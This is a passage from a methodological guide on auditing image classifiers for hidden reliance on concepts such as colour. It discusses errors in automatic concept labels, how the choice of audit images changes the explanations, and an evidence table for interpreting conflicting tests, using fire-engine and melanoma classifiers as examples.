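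Automatic labels are common because expert ones are expensive. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared the two on three datasets and found that they could differ considerably, even when experts had written the concept descriptions. A high average accuracy can hide such differences. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 93% for automatic labels on hazelnut photographs. But precision was only 76% and recall 77%, so about a quarter of the labels marking a concept as present were wrong, and the labeller missed about a quarter of the real cases. Concepts spread over the surface, such as uneven tone, were particularly difficult, and the paper notes that they can be arbitrary even for experts.

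Labelling errors also affect image matching. Rahman and colleagues matched skin images using labels from one concept model, and the groups were well balanced by those labels. When measured with their other concept model, the groups differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations in concepts that were supposed to match. They recommend checking the balance with a second set of labels.

When auditing whether a classifier relies on red, the most useful check is to have people label every photograph in the two rare groups and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because any lime-yellow engines that the software labelled red will be in the large group of "red" fire engines. The people labelling should not know the classifier's predictions, which could influence how they label a borderline orange vehicle.

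### Audit photographs that differ from real traffic

Even with perfect labels, the result depends on which photographs the auditor uses. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled images. For the class "hockey arena", one collection gave the concepts grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, and the other gave plaything and road. CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078 across the two collections, although the CAVs could identify their concepts reasonably well in both. The researchers suspect that differences in the images caused this. Dogs, for example, appeared in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.

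Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend audit images that resemble the classifier's training data. Such images are sensible for describing how a classifier normally behaves, but an audit that uses them can miss a proxy cue because, as Drenkow and colleagues warn, test data can hide shortcuts.

An auditor can test for reliance on colour and estimate its consequences separately. A test set with many non-red fire engines and red vans is best for detecting reliance. To estimate the consequences, the auditor can then weight the results to match the mix of engine colours where people will use the classifier. If the classifier recognises 90% of red engines and 80% of non-red ones, it will miss 11% of the engines in a city where one in ten is non-red, and 20% in a city where they are all lime-yellow. This assumes that the recognition rate for each colour is the same everywhere, which may be false if the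 second city's engines also have a different shape.

### When the tests disagree

An auditor who runs several kinds of test will often get results that seem to conflict. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which audits measures of text, recommends an evidence table for each suspected cue, with a row for each test that gives the result and the assumption behind it. The assumptions usually suggest where to look for the explanation:

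| Results | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes red, but recolouring has no effect | The network doesn't use the colour it encodes; the edit was too slight; the sample was too small; or the class score moved without changing any label | Check that the edit changes the encoded colour, compare class scores, and calculate an upper bound on the flip rate |
| The prediction depends on colour given the label, but recolouring has no effect | The classifier uses something that accompanies red, such as ladders; the colour labels are wrong; or the edit missed the part of the colour that matters | Compare red and non-red engines with the same equipment, then edit the ladders instead |
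| Recolouring has an effect, but the prediction does not depend on colour given the label | The classifier reacts to traces of editing; there are too few non-red engines; or another difference between the groups cancels the effect of colour | Recolour the vehicles to another shade of red, then collect more non-red engines and match them for equipment |

The last explanation in the table is easy to overlook. Suppose red paint raises the recognition rate by 10 points, but the lime-yellow engines are newer and have more conspicuous ladders, which raises their rate by 10 points too. The classifier then recognises both groups equally often, so comparing their recognition rates would not reveal that it relies on colour, but recolouring the engines in the photographs would.

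Sometimes the next test doesn't settle whether a classifier relies on a concept. In real photographs, all six of Rahman and colleagues' main melanoma classifiers tended to give lower scores to lesions with more regression structures (faded areas), once colour and the other measured concepts were accounted for. But when the researchers generated lesions and raised the setting for these structures, the scores went up. They analysed the setting's side effects, but the same analysis had failed on two of the four original controls for this concept, so it could not explain the conflict. Classifiers trained on a second dataset also did not consistently show the rise. An auditor with results like these should report both and leave the question open.
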